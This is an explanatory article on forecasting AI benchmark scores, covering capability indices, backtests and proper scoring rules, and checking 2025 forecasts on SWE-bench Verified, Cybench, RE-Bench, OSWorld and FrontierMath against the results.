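On the invented benchmark, suppose that the best system's capability was 1200 at month 0 and rises by 10 a month, and that the S-curve gives 20% at 1200 and 50% at 1320. At month 36 the capability is 1560 and the forecast score is 94%, the same as before. The forecasts match because substituting the first formula into the second gives σ(ect + ed + f), which is again an S-curve in time, with a = ec and b = ed + f. Forecasting capability first lets the forecaster use more data, because many models have a capability score but no result on the benchmark in question, and models that never set a record still help the forecaster estimate how capability and score are related.

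Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, measured how much this helps. They compared six methods of predicting a model's benchmark score from either its release date or its training compute, directly or by first predicting one of two capability scores. The first was the model's chess-style Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. The second was the first principal component, the weighted sum of a model's benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models.

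They ran a backtest on 38 models and six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions. They divided the models by release date into four groups of roughly equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted it to the first two and tested it on the third, then fitted it to the first three and tested it on the fourth. Because they aimed to forecast the best scores, they counted errors only for frontier models, meaning those that no model with an earlier date (or less compute) had outscored.

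The table gives the root-mean-square error in percentage points, a kind of average in which large misses count for more.

| Route to the benchmark score | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the first principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Predicting scores from the date in two steps instead of directly cut the error by about a quarter with Elo ratings as the intermediate measure, and by about a third with the principal component. Predictions from the date were also more accurate than predictions from compute on both two-step routes, but not on the direct one.

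Pimpale and colleagues suspect that date works well because it reflects both the growth of training compute and the improvement of algorithms, while compute reflects only the former. With better algorithms, a new model can outscore an older one trained with the same amount of compute. Their compute figures also covered only the main phase of training, leaving out later fine-tuning and the compute used to generate answers.

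However, date is useful only for predicting the scores of the best models. In a separate test on all the models, date was the worst of the four predictors, with an error of 14.6 points, compared with 10.2 for compute, 8.0 for Elo ratings and 6.8 for the principal component. Companies release small, cheap models alongside large ones, so a recent model isn't necessarily a strong one.

The backtest is weak evidence about forecasts a year ahead. The 38 models all came out within about 18 months of each other, and some test windows were only two months long. There were few frontier models to test on, so one or two bad misses could account for a figure like the 19.7 points for compute through Elo. All 38 were open models, which anyone can download, but closed models set most records. The six methods also did not include persistence, which may have done well over two months, so the table doesn't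 show that any of the formulas beat it.

For their real forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used the release date to predict a model's Elo rating, and the Elo rating to predict its benchmark scores. They chose Elo because nearly every leading model has a rating, while many lack the benchmark results needed to calculate the principal component. Elo ratings also have no maximum. But a rating only compares a model with the others on the site, and that group keeps changing.

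They also had to decide which scores to fit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their own simple tools and 62% with the best public ones, so they made two forecasts for January 2026, 54% with simple tools and 87% with the best. The second forecast was about six points above the best score at the end of 2025. The two forecasts differ by 33 points, a far larger difference than any choice of formula made in the backtest.

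### One scale for many benchmarks

A forecaster can also calculate capability from benchmark results alone, without people's votes. The difficulty is that old and new models have few informative tests in common. An early model scores close to zero on FrontierMath, and a recent one scores close to 100% on the tests that people used for early models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this by linking tests through the models that took several of them. Their formula is:

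score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, α is large, and the score rises steeply once models reach that level.

A model with a capability of 2.0 would score 27% on a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 2. If capability rises by 0.55 a year, the score would be 52% after one year and 77% after two. With a slope of 4, the three scores would be 12%, 55% and 92%.

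Ho and colleagues fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, because adding the same number to every capability and difficulty doesn't change any forecast. They set the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

Although the formula contains no dates, the capability of the best models rose roughly in a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). That is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues also estimated that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Their estimates ranged from no fall to a fiftyfold fall, but the central figure supports the explanation of why date can predict benchmark scores better than compute can.

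To test the trend, Ho and colleagues fitted a line to models released before September 2024 and compared it with the following year's models. The line was slightly too low, probably because of the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Every model that set a capability record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The researchers had deliberately picked the least favourable starting date, so the small error is fairly encouraging, but this is only one test covering one year.

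They also found that the pace increased in the spring of 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This is uncertain, because their method wrongly reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average when tested on artificial data with a constant pace. The choice of rate matters for long forecasts, since over three years a rate of 0.69 adds about 0.4 units more than a rate of 0.55, or around nine months of progress at the slower rate.

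A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% predicted held-out scores about as well as the S-curve did, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points for both.

The method's forecasts of best scores tend to be too low for three reasons. First, the newest benchmarks have few good results so far, and Ho and colleagues think this makes the fit overestimate how difficult those benchmarks are. Second, they left out models with software built for one benchmark, although such combinations often set the record. Third, some models are unusually good at one kind of task, and the best score on a test often comes from such a model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than its general capability implied. Where specialisation is strong, Ho and colleagues suggest extrapolating the benchmark's own scores instead.

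Epoch AI maintains a continuously updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses 41 benchmarks. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and has no maximum. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to receive a score. Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever it adds data, so an old model's score can change even if nobody has tested it again. Anyone who forecasts the index should save the values they started from.

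Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, examined how much a single number per model leaves out. They collected scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, hid half of each model's scores and tried 84 ways of predicting them. Two numbers per model worked best. The first was general strength, and the second distinguished models better at coding and long documents from those better at competition mathematics and searching the web. Their chosen method works in log-odds and had a median error of 4.6 points, though a version based on ranks was almost as good.

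Predictions for newly released models used only older models' results and five of the new model's own scores, and their median error was 4.8 points. A few of a model's scores are therefore enough to estimate most of the rest. Someone forecasting a year ahead has no scores for future models and must extrapolate the trend in capability, which is less certain.

### From a curve to a range

A fitted curve gives only one number for each date, so Pimpale and colleagues used bootstrapping to estimate a range. They drew 10,000 random samples from their data, with some models appearing more than once and others not at all, and refitted the curves to each sample. The spread of the results shows how much the forecast depends on which models are in the data. The researchers' central estimate for when the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 90% was March 2026, with a 95% range from October 2025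 to September 2027. For a score of 1 on RE-Bench, where they had results for only a few models, the range ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

Both ranges extend further toward later dates than toward earlier ones because the time required is the remaining distance divided by the speed. On the first invented benchmark, the S-curve reaches 90% at month 31. If progress after month 12 is 25% faster, that happens about four months earlier, and if it is 25% slower, about six months later.

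Bootstrapping assumes that the formula is right and that the trend will continue, so it can't account for new developments such as reasoning models, which Pimpale and colleagues warned might make their forecasts too low. Past errors are a better basis for a range because they include the effects of whatever surprises occurred. If errors follow a bell curve, a root-mean-square error of 9.5 points implies an 80% range of about 12 points on either side of the forecast. But the 9.5-point error comes from test windows of a few months, so a forecast for a full year needs a wider range.

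## Scoring a forecast once the result is in

There are several ways to measure how far a forecast missed, and they can rank the same two forecasts differently. In a new invented example, a benchmark's best score is 40%, a forecaster predicts that it will be 70% twelve months later, and it turns out to be 82%.

| Measure | In points | In log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the forecast's error | 12 | 0.67 |
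| Size of persistence's error | 42 | 1.92 |
| Months early | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| Skill against persistence | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Pace multiplier | 1.40 | 1.53 |

### Error in points and in log-odds

The error in points is the forecast minus the result, here 70 − 82 = −12. A negative error means the forecast was too low. A forecaster who is 12 points too low on one benchmark and 12 too high on another has an average error of 0, which suggests no general bias, but the typical size of the error is still 12. A record should give both the average error and the typical size.

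Error in percentage points is easy to understand and works well in the middle of the range, but near the ceiling it makes almost every forecaster look accurate. A forecast of 97% can't be more than 3 points too low, so forecasters can lower their average error by adding nearly saturated benchmarks.

Log-odds remove this advantage. The forecast of 70% has log-odds of 0.85 and the result of 82% has log-odds of 1.52, a difference of 0.67. This means the odds of solving a task were about twice what the forecaster expected. On this scale, forecasting 97% when the result is 99% is a larger error (1.12) than the 12-point miss. But on a test with 100 tasks, those two points are two tasks, which might be faulty. The error also depends on the assumed ceiling. If faulty tasks limit scores to 90%, the forecaster should first divide both the forecast and the result by 0.9, which increases the error from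 0.67 to 1.07. Log-odds are the better scale for comparing benchmarks at different stages, as long as the scores aren't within a few points of either end.

### Error in time

An error in time is how much earlier or later than forecast a score was reached. Suppose the best score was forecast to reach 70% in month 12, but a model released in month 9 raised it from 61% to 74%. The best score then reached the forecast level three months early.

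Another method is to calculate when the forecast would have reached the actual result. A straight line from 40% to 70% in twelve months reaches 82% at month 16.8, so the result came 4.8 months early. A straight line in log-odds reaches 82% at month 18.4, which makes the result 6.4 months early. The two methods give different results partly because best scores rise in jumps.

The natural way to score a milestone forecast is by how far its date was from the actual one, which shows that some failed forecasts were only premature. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that grades its own predictions, counts one from 2018 as a miss. It had predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war, and by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls.

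The measure is unreliable where the forecast curve is nearly flat. On the log-odds line above, going from 96% to 98% takes almost seven months, so a two-point miss counts as a miss of almost seven months. If the best score hasn't reached the forecast level yet, the forecaster knows only the minimum delay.

### Skill against persistence

A 12-point error is good if the best score rose by 42 points and poor if it rose by 5. Skill takes this into account by comparing the forecast's error with that of the persistence baseline:

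skill = 1 − |result − forecast| / |result − start|

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and a forecast of no change has a skill of 0. Here the skill is 1 − 12/42 = 0.71, so the forecast's error was 71% smaller than the baseline's.

The formula gives extreme scores when the result is very close to the baseline. If the result had been 42%, the baseline's error would have been 2 points, the forecast's 28, and the skill −13. One such question would dominate an average of skill scores, so it is better to total the forecast's errors and the baseline's errors across all questions, then calculate skill from the two totals.

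Persistence is also easy to beat when scores are rising. Even a forecast of 41% would have had slightly positive skill. Forecasters should therefore compare their forecasts with a simple trend line as well. A baseline even weaker than persistence can make a trivial method look skilful. In the LiveCodeBench results of Thomas and colleagues, for example, persistence has a skill of 0.45 against the average of all past scores.

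### The pace multiplier

The pace multiplier is observed progress divided by predicted progress over the same period:

pace = (result − start) / (forecast − start)

In the example, the pace is 42/30 = 1.4. A pace of 1 means progress is on schedule. The units cancel out, so the measure suits a scenario that predicts revenue and computing power as well as test scores.

Skill can be calculated from pace. If progress is faster than forecast, skill is 1/pace, so a pace of 1.4 gives the 0.71 found above. If progress is slower than forecast, skill is 2 − 1/pace, which is negative for any pace below 0.5. When a benchmark improves at 45% of the predicted pace, for example, the forecast is further from the result than an assumption of no change would have been.

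If the starting score were 60% instead of 40%, the pace would be 2.2, but the error would still be 12 points. When the forecast change is very small, the pace can be enormous or negative.

The average of several paces depends on which mean is used. If one quantity moved at half the predicted speed and another at double, their paces are 0.5 and 2. The arithmetic mean is 1.25, while the geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 1. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives aggregates from 58% to 84% for the same set of predictions, depending on how it groups and combines them.

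### Scoring probabilities

All these measures ignore how confident the forecaster was. Suppose two people forecast a median of 70%, with bell curves around it, and the result is 82%. The bold forecaster's curve has a standard deviation of 5 points, which gives an 80% range of about 64% to 76%. The cautious forecaster's has a standard deviation of 10 points and an 80% range of about 57% to 83%. Both have an error of 12 points, but the result was much less surprising to the cautious forecaster.

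*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews the usual ways to score such forecasts. The versions below are penalties, so lower scores are better, though some authors reverse the sign.

The Brier score is for events that either happen or don't. If p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is (p − y)².

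The logarithmic score is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes severely, and the penalty is infinite if the forecaster gave 0% to what happened.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is for quantities, such as a benchmark score:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the result will be at most x. The other term is 1 if the actual result, y, is at most x, and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold x. The total is in points, and for a forecast of a single number it equals the size of the error.

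| | Bold forecaster | Cautious forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a score of at least 80% | 2% | 16% |
| Brier score for that event | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Logarithmic score for that event | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| CRPS | 9.2 | 7.5 |

The cautious forecaster does better on all three. If the result had been exactly 70%, the bold one would have had a better CRPS (1.2 against 2.3). Someone who had said only "70%" would have had a CRPS of 12 for the actual result, so even the bold forecaster gained by giving a range.

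In *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, Du (2020) points out that CRPS gives better scores to results near the forecast's median, even if the forecaster considered them very unlikely. This could easily happen with forecasts of the best benchmark scores. Suppose a forecaster expects about 50% if no strong model comes out and about 80% if one does, considers the two cases equally likely, and gives almost no probability to scores in between. If each of the two peaks has a standard deviation of 3 points, a result of 65% gets a better CRPS (6.7) than a result of 80% (7.9), although the forecaster had practically ruled out 65%. Du also shows that changing the scale, for example from points to log-odds, can change which forecast gets the better CRPS, but not which gets the better logarithmic score. He recommends always including the logarithmic score.

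Many people give only an 80% range. A suitable penalty is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the result falls outside it. The cautious forecaster's penalty is then about 26, and the bold one's is about 69.

### Why honesty pays

A scoring rule is proper if no forecaster can expect a better score by reporting something other than what they believe. It is strictly proper if they would expect a worse score from any other report. The Brier score, the logarithmic score and CRPS are all strictly proper.

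For the Brier score, a little algebra shows why. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but reports q, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The reported probability affects only the first term on the right, which is smallest when q = p. Someone who believes the probability is 70% and reports 70% expects a penalty of 0.21. Reporting 90% instead raises the expected penalty to 0.25.

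*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives the absolute difference between the probability and the outcome as an example of an improper scoring rule. This rule rewards exaggeration, because a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely has an expected penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

*Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, notes that skill calculated from Brier scores isn't proper either. Suppose the baseline gives an event 20% and a forecaster believes 50%. If the event doesn't happen, the baseline's penalty is 0.04, and dividing by that small number magnifies the forecaster's own penalty. The forecaster therefore gets the best expected skill on that question by reporting about 6%. Dividing the forecaster's total penalty over many questions by the baseline's total, instead of dividing question by question, weakens the incentive to misreport.

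Proper scoring rules can still rank forecasters differently. Suppose one forecaster gives 99% to nine events and 0.1% to a tenth, another gives 60% to each, and all ten happen. The first has the better Brier score (0.10 against 0.16), but the second has the better logarithmic score (0.51 against 0.70). Waghmare and Ziegel note that such disagreements between imperfect forecasters can persist even with unlimited data, so the choice of rule depends on which errors matter most. Forecasters should announce the rule before the results are in.

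Grading errors also affect the choice of scoring rule. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) analyses a case in which true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and graders record 5% of outcomes wrongly. A forecaster who knows every true probability can then improve their average logarithmic score by never forecasting below 9% or above 91%. Such errors are a concern for benchmark forecasts, as the late correction to OSWorld's 2025 result showed.

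### Checking calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and if 80% ranges contain about 80% of results. Checking the ranges only requires counting the results that fall inside them, but a short record is weak evidence about calibration. If a calibrated forecaster gives 80% ranges for ten independent questions, there is a 97% chance that at least six results will fall inside them. A forecaster whose "80%" ranges contain only 60% of results in the long run still has about a one-in-six chance of getting eight or more out of ten. With 100 independent questions, the share of results inside the ranges would typically be within about 4 percentage points of the true rate.

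Having many forecasters doesn't solve this problem. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports how often respondents' 80% ranges contained the result on seven questions. The share varied from 58% for AI companies' revenue to 87% for SWE-bench Verified, and pooling all 906 ranges gives about 77%. That is close to 80%, but the ranges were tested against only seven results, so one unexpected result could make many of them miss. Most respondents also skipped the ranges, which were optional, so those who gave them may have been unusually careful.

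Judging forecasts by calibration alone can also penalise useful ones. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about who is more likely to be chosen. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. This second forecaster looks miscalibrated, because one in five of the favourites won instead of one in ten, but receives a lower total Brier penalty, 0.85 against 0.99.

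Average Brier scores are also biased, since they depend mostly on questions with middling probabilities. In another of Paleka and colleagues' examples, half the questions are coin tosses and half are rare events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but guesses on the coin tosses gets an average penalty of about 0.125. One who knows only the base rate of the rare events but cuts the penalty on the coin tosses from 0.25 to 0.15 does better, with an average of about 0.10. A record should therefore show results for different kinds of question separately.

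### Why ten forecasts may count as two or three

Benchmark forecasts are rarely independent, because the same AI systems set the records on many tests. If an unexpectedly strong model comes out, forecasts for coding, mathematics and computer use may all be too low.

The cost of this can be calculated. Suppose there are n forecasts whose errors all have variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is then

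(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With independent errors it would be σ²/n. The effective sample size is the number of independent forecasts that would give the same precision:

effective n = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For ten forecasts and a correlation of 0.4, the effective sample size is 10/4.6, or about 2.2. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives the formula for repeated attempts at one problem and shows that it also holds when the correlations differ, with ρ as their average. The effective sample size never exceeds 1/ρ, however large n is.

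| Forecasts | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 1.2 |

The right value of ρ for benchmark forecasts is uncertain. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found an average rank correlation of 0.79 between models' scores on twelve benchmarks, and every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated. Forecast errors should be less correlated than these scores, because newer models tend to score higher on everything and forecasters already expect that rise. Release date explained about half the variation in the main factor behind the scores. A ρ of 0.3 or 0.4 is a guess, but zero is very unlikely.

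Dependence between questions also distorts tests of calibration. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) examines a method that weights experts by their answers to test questions and treats those questions as independent. In simulations with related questions, a test meant to reject 5% of calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them. In three real studies, 18 to 21 questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

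When the questions in a forecasting contest are related, bold forecasters tend to win. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a set of coins that are all biased the same way. There is an equal chance that they all land heads two-thirds of the time or all land heads one-third of the time, so the honest forecast for each toss is 50% heads. After many tosses, the winner is almost certain to be someone who bet on one of the two cases throughout, even though honest forecasters do better on average over many such contests. Similarly, after a year of fast AI progress, the top of a leaderboard will contain many people who predicted fast progress on everything. Forecasts for several different years are therefore a better test of skill than forecasts for more benchmarks in the same year.

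### Which forecasts get a score

A record is also misleading if the results affect which forecasts it includes. Kokotajlo's reputation rests partly on "What 2026 Looks Like", an earlier blog post that, according to Astral Codex Ten, could pass for a somewhat garbled history of the years that followed. If 200 people write such posts and each has a 2% chance of looking right by luck, about four will seem impressive, and readers will forget most of the others. The earlier success is still some evidence of skill, but AI 2027 is a fairer test because readers were paying attention to it before anyone knew the results.

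One safeguard is to publish the whole record. The State of AI Report's page of successful predictions also gives the totals for all 69 graded forecasts: 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

Dropping questions later has a similar effect. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an August 2026 grading of AI 2027, leaves out the scenario's benchmark predictions for mid-2025. There can be good reasons to drop old predictions, but the new average then can't be compared directly with the old one.

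Backtests are especially vulnerable to bias, because someone chooses the questions after the answers are known. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. Anyone who learns that the question was resolved by 2025 can work out that the answer was "no", because she would have turned 100 in 2026. Likewise, a backtest of when benchmark scores reach 90% makes progress look too fast if it leaves out the benchmarks that haven't reached it yet.

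Finally, graders who know both the forecast and the outcome can be generous. Of the State of AI Report's ten predictions from 2025, two were hits, five were partial hits and three were misses, so its success rate is 20% if partial hits count for nothing and 45% if they count as half. Its publishers grade the predictions themselves and advise readers to be suspicious of the partial hits.

Graders can also disagree about which result to count when the forecast is a single number. AI 2027 forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. AI Futures Project counted a score of 74.5% from Claude Opus 4.1. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside assessment, credited the same model with 80%, also cited 82% from a model released in late September, and called the forecast "remarkably close". The forecast missed by 10.5 points if the result was 74.5%, and by 3 points if it was 82%. Graders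 have less opportunity to choose the more convenient number if they determine the result from the written rules before seeing the forecast.

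## A simple model and 421 people on the same benchmarks in 2025

Around the start of 2025, Pimpale and colleagues and the 421 people who answered AI Digest's survey predicted nearly the same set of benchmark scores for the end of the year. Three benchmarks appear in both sets. Pimpale and colleagues used the two-step model, which predicts an Elo rating from a release date and then a benchmark score from that rating.

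| Benchmark | Best score, end of 2024 | Formula, January 2026 | Survey median, end of 2025 | Result, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 62% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 45% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | – | 40% | 40.7% |

The formula's SWE-bench Verified and Cybench figures are for strong elicitation. Its RE-Bench figure comes from lightly elicited results, because no others were public. The 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified came from Claude Opus 4.5, which ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner* described as the new state of the art.

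The next table gives each forecast minus the result, so a negative number means the forecast was too low. The number in brackets is the size of the error in log-odds. For RE-Bench, this assumes a maximum score of 1.82.

| Benchmark | Persistence | Formula | Survey median |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −18.9 (0.95) | +6.1 (0.46) | +7.1 (0.55) |
| Cybench | −37 (1.72) | −16 (0.85) | −20 (1.03) |
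| RE-Bench | −0.52 (1.18) | −0.40 (0.89) | −0.03 (0.07) |
| OSWorld | −48.1 (2.10) | – | −12.6 (0.57) |
| FrontierMath | −16.7 (0.78) | – | −0.7 (0.03) |

Both forecasts beat persistence on every benchmark they covered. On SWE-bench Verified and Cybench together, the formula's skill against persistence, measured in log-odds, is 0.51 and the survey's is 0.41. Adding RE-Bench puts the survey ahead, 0.57 to 0.43. Two or three questions from a single year are too few to show which method is better.

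The formula's forecasts and the people's were also both too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench and RE-Bench, so averaging them would have helped very little.

### How comparable the two forecasts are

The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts date from later, in February and March 2025, but the newest AI model in their data was OpenAI's o1, from December 2024. Most survey respondents had newer information. According to AI Futures Project, 275 of the 413 people on the survey's leaderboard forecast after OpenAI had announced o3.

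The target dates differ by a few weeks at most, which made no difference on SWE-bench Verified because the best score did not change in January 2026. The paper gives the formula's forecast as 87% in its abstract and results but 85% in its list of contributions. The error is 6 points with the first figure and 4 with the second.

Elicitation matters most on RE-Bench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 0.51 in the data that METR shared with Pimpale and colleagues, but the survey's starting value for the same model was 0.61, from 128 attempts at each problem. The year-end score of 1.13 also came from repeated attempts. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro 16 two-hour attempts at each problem and, on most problems, counted the best one, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). It left out two of the seven problems because they need internet access.

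The formula's 0.73 was therefore a forecast of something slightly easier to underestimate than the best score. If elicitation added about 0.10 at the end of 2025, as it did a year earlier, it accounts for a quarter of the 0.40 miss, and faster progress than the trend implied accounts for the rest.

The result itself is also uncertain. In February 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reported an average of 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro, not the 1.13 that the survey's organisers had accepted. With the lower figure, the survey median would still look good, at 0.06 too high instead of 0.03 too low, and the formula's miss would shrink to 0.31.

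### Why SWE-bench Verified came in low

Respondents told Epoch AI they expected a high score because coding tasks suit reasoning models and companies put special effort into this benchmark. Many forecast a score near 90%, where they expected the benchmark to saturate, because scores tend to rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-curve.

Epoch AI agreed with these arguments and found it slightly puzzling that the score stopped at 81%. It doubted that faulty tasks were the cause, because the many AI models it had tested had together solved 87% of the tasks. OpenAI's later audit found more faulty tasks than Epoch had assumed, but a ceiling from faulty tasks still doesn't fit the timing well, because progress was slower than forecast all year. In log-odds, the best score rose by about 0.08 a month from January to early August 2025 and by about 0.07 a month from then to the end of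 the year, while the formula's forecast required 0.12. Scores levelled off only afterwards. In February 2026, four of the leading models in Google DeepMind's comparison scored between 79.6% and 80.8%.

The starting value is a simpler explanation for part of the survey's miss. After OpenAI announced o3, respondents saw a best score of 71.7%, which the organisers later disqualified. Going from 71.7% to 88% is a rise of 1.06 in log-odds. The same rise from the valid score of 62% gives about 82.5%, less than two points above the result. This is only a rough correction, since earlier respondents saw 55% and some later ones apparently still reasoned from that score.

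The formula had a different problem. For the strong-elicitation forecast, Pimpale and colleagues combined results they had obtained with simple tools and the best results on public leaderboards, which other teams had obtained with software tuned for the benchmark. If the tuned results came mainly from newer models, the switch to better tools would have made the curve too steep.

AI 2027 overshot on this benchmark as well, which AI Futures Project noted when it compared the scenario with the survey.

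### Why Cybench came in high

The starting value also misled people on Cybench, but in the opposite direction, because the organisers gave it as 35% instead of 45%. The median forecast of 62% was a rise of 1.11 in log-odds from 35%. The same rise from 45% would have given a forecast of 71% and cut the miss from 20 points to 11.

Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations respondents had written and suggested two further causes. Some people reasoned only that the challenges were hard, without extrapolating the trend. Others expected companies not to publish high scores, since a model that is good at hacking contests might attract unwelcome scrutiny.

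The second argument was reasonable but turned out to be wrong. AI companies test for hacking ability as part of their safety work, and some publish the results. Anthropic, for example, has a section on the cybersecurity test Cybench in one of its system cards, the long safety documents it releases with its models. A forecaster asked for the best *published* score has to predict both how capable models will be and what companies will disclose, and it would help to write down the two guesses separately.

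The forecasting site Metaculus put the same questions to its users in its *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*. In early 2025, 8 people forecast 70.3% for Cybench and 10 people forecast 70.8% for OSWorld, both closer to the actual results than the larger survey's medians. But 12 people forecast 89.3% for SWE-bench Verified, making the same mistake as everyone else.

A more technical reason for the formula's low forecast is that S-curves are unreliable at low scores. In Pimpale and colleagues' own tests, no AI model solved more than 8 of the 40 challenges, and most solved 4 or fewer. There were also few results from well-tuned software to add, which is probably why the forecasts for simple tools (55%) and strong elicitation (66%) were so close.

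Reasoning models are the other likely reason the forecasts for RE-Bench and Cybench were too low. Only two of the 17 AI models in the paper's data, o1 and o1-mini, were reasoning models. On RE-Bench, o1 scored 0.47, slightly less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the data contained no sign that reasoning would help there. Pimpale and colleagues warned that having so few reasoning models might make their forecasts too low. They were right about those two benchmarks, but this can't explain their forecast for SWE-bench Verified, which was too high.

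### OSWorld and FrontierMath

The OSWorld forecast of 60% was 12.6 points too low. According to Epoch AI, people who forecast low scores thought the tasks depended on understanding images of the screen, a weakness of language models at the time. But a system can do many of the tasks without the graphical interface. People who forecast high scores expected engineers to remove the obstacles one by one.

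Trend lines would have done worse than the survey. The best score was 12.2% in April 2024 and 24.5% at the end of 2024. A straight line through those two points reaches about 43% at the end of 2025, and an S-curve reaches about 54%. The comparison is rough because the maintainers replaced most of the tasks between the forecast and the result.

The median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but this was partly luck. The best score was 2% when the survey opened. While it was open, OpenAI reported about 24% for o3, which was already higher than the median forecast up to that point for the end of 2025. Epoch AI found that people who answered before the announcement were around 30 points too low, and people who answered after it were around 10 points too high. The combined median was close to the result because the survey was open for a few weeks on each side of the announcement.

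The Epoch AI writer who covered the survey had expected more than 50% and considered 75% a reasonable forecast. About a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a system that could solve most of both would score about 75%. In hindsight, the writer thought that these levels poorly predicted which problems an AI system can solve, and that the jump from 2% to 24% in one month had made the trend look steeper than it was.

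### When the formula's milestones arrived

Pimpale and colleagues also estimated when the best score on each of the three benchmarks would reach a chosen level. All three estimates can now be checked.

| Level | Central estimate | 95% range | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 | April 2026 |
| 90% on Cybench | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 | Probably by April 2026 |
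| 1.0 on RE-Bench | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 | August to November 2025 |

Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model is dated 7 April 2026, so the forecast was about a month early. Few forecasts of this kind get closer, but the best score did not follow the smooth curve. It had been at about 81% since the previous year and then rose 13 points in one step. In log-odds, that step was 1.29, more than the rise during the whole of 2025. At the end of March the best score was still nine points short of the forecast, and about a week later it was above the curve.

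The 93.9% score is also somewhat suspect, because OpenAI's audit had found serious faults in about 16% of the tasks, which leaves only about 84% without them. The model may have scored above 84% partly because it saw some of the answers in training.

On Cybench, Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran. That is 87.5% of the full set of 40, so solving one of the five untested challenges would have brought it to 90%. An earlier model may have reached 90% first. Either way, models reached that level at least eight months before the central estimate, at the edge of the 95% range or outside it.

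The RE-Bench forecast was further off. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) gave an average of 0.96 on 1 August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro was above 1 in November, whichever of its two reported averages is correct. The central estimate was therefore more than a year too late. The result falls inside the forecast range, but that was likely because the range spans almost eight years. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 1.27 in February 2026, well above the formula's forecast for the previous month.

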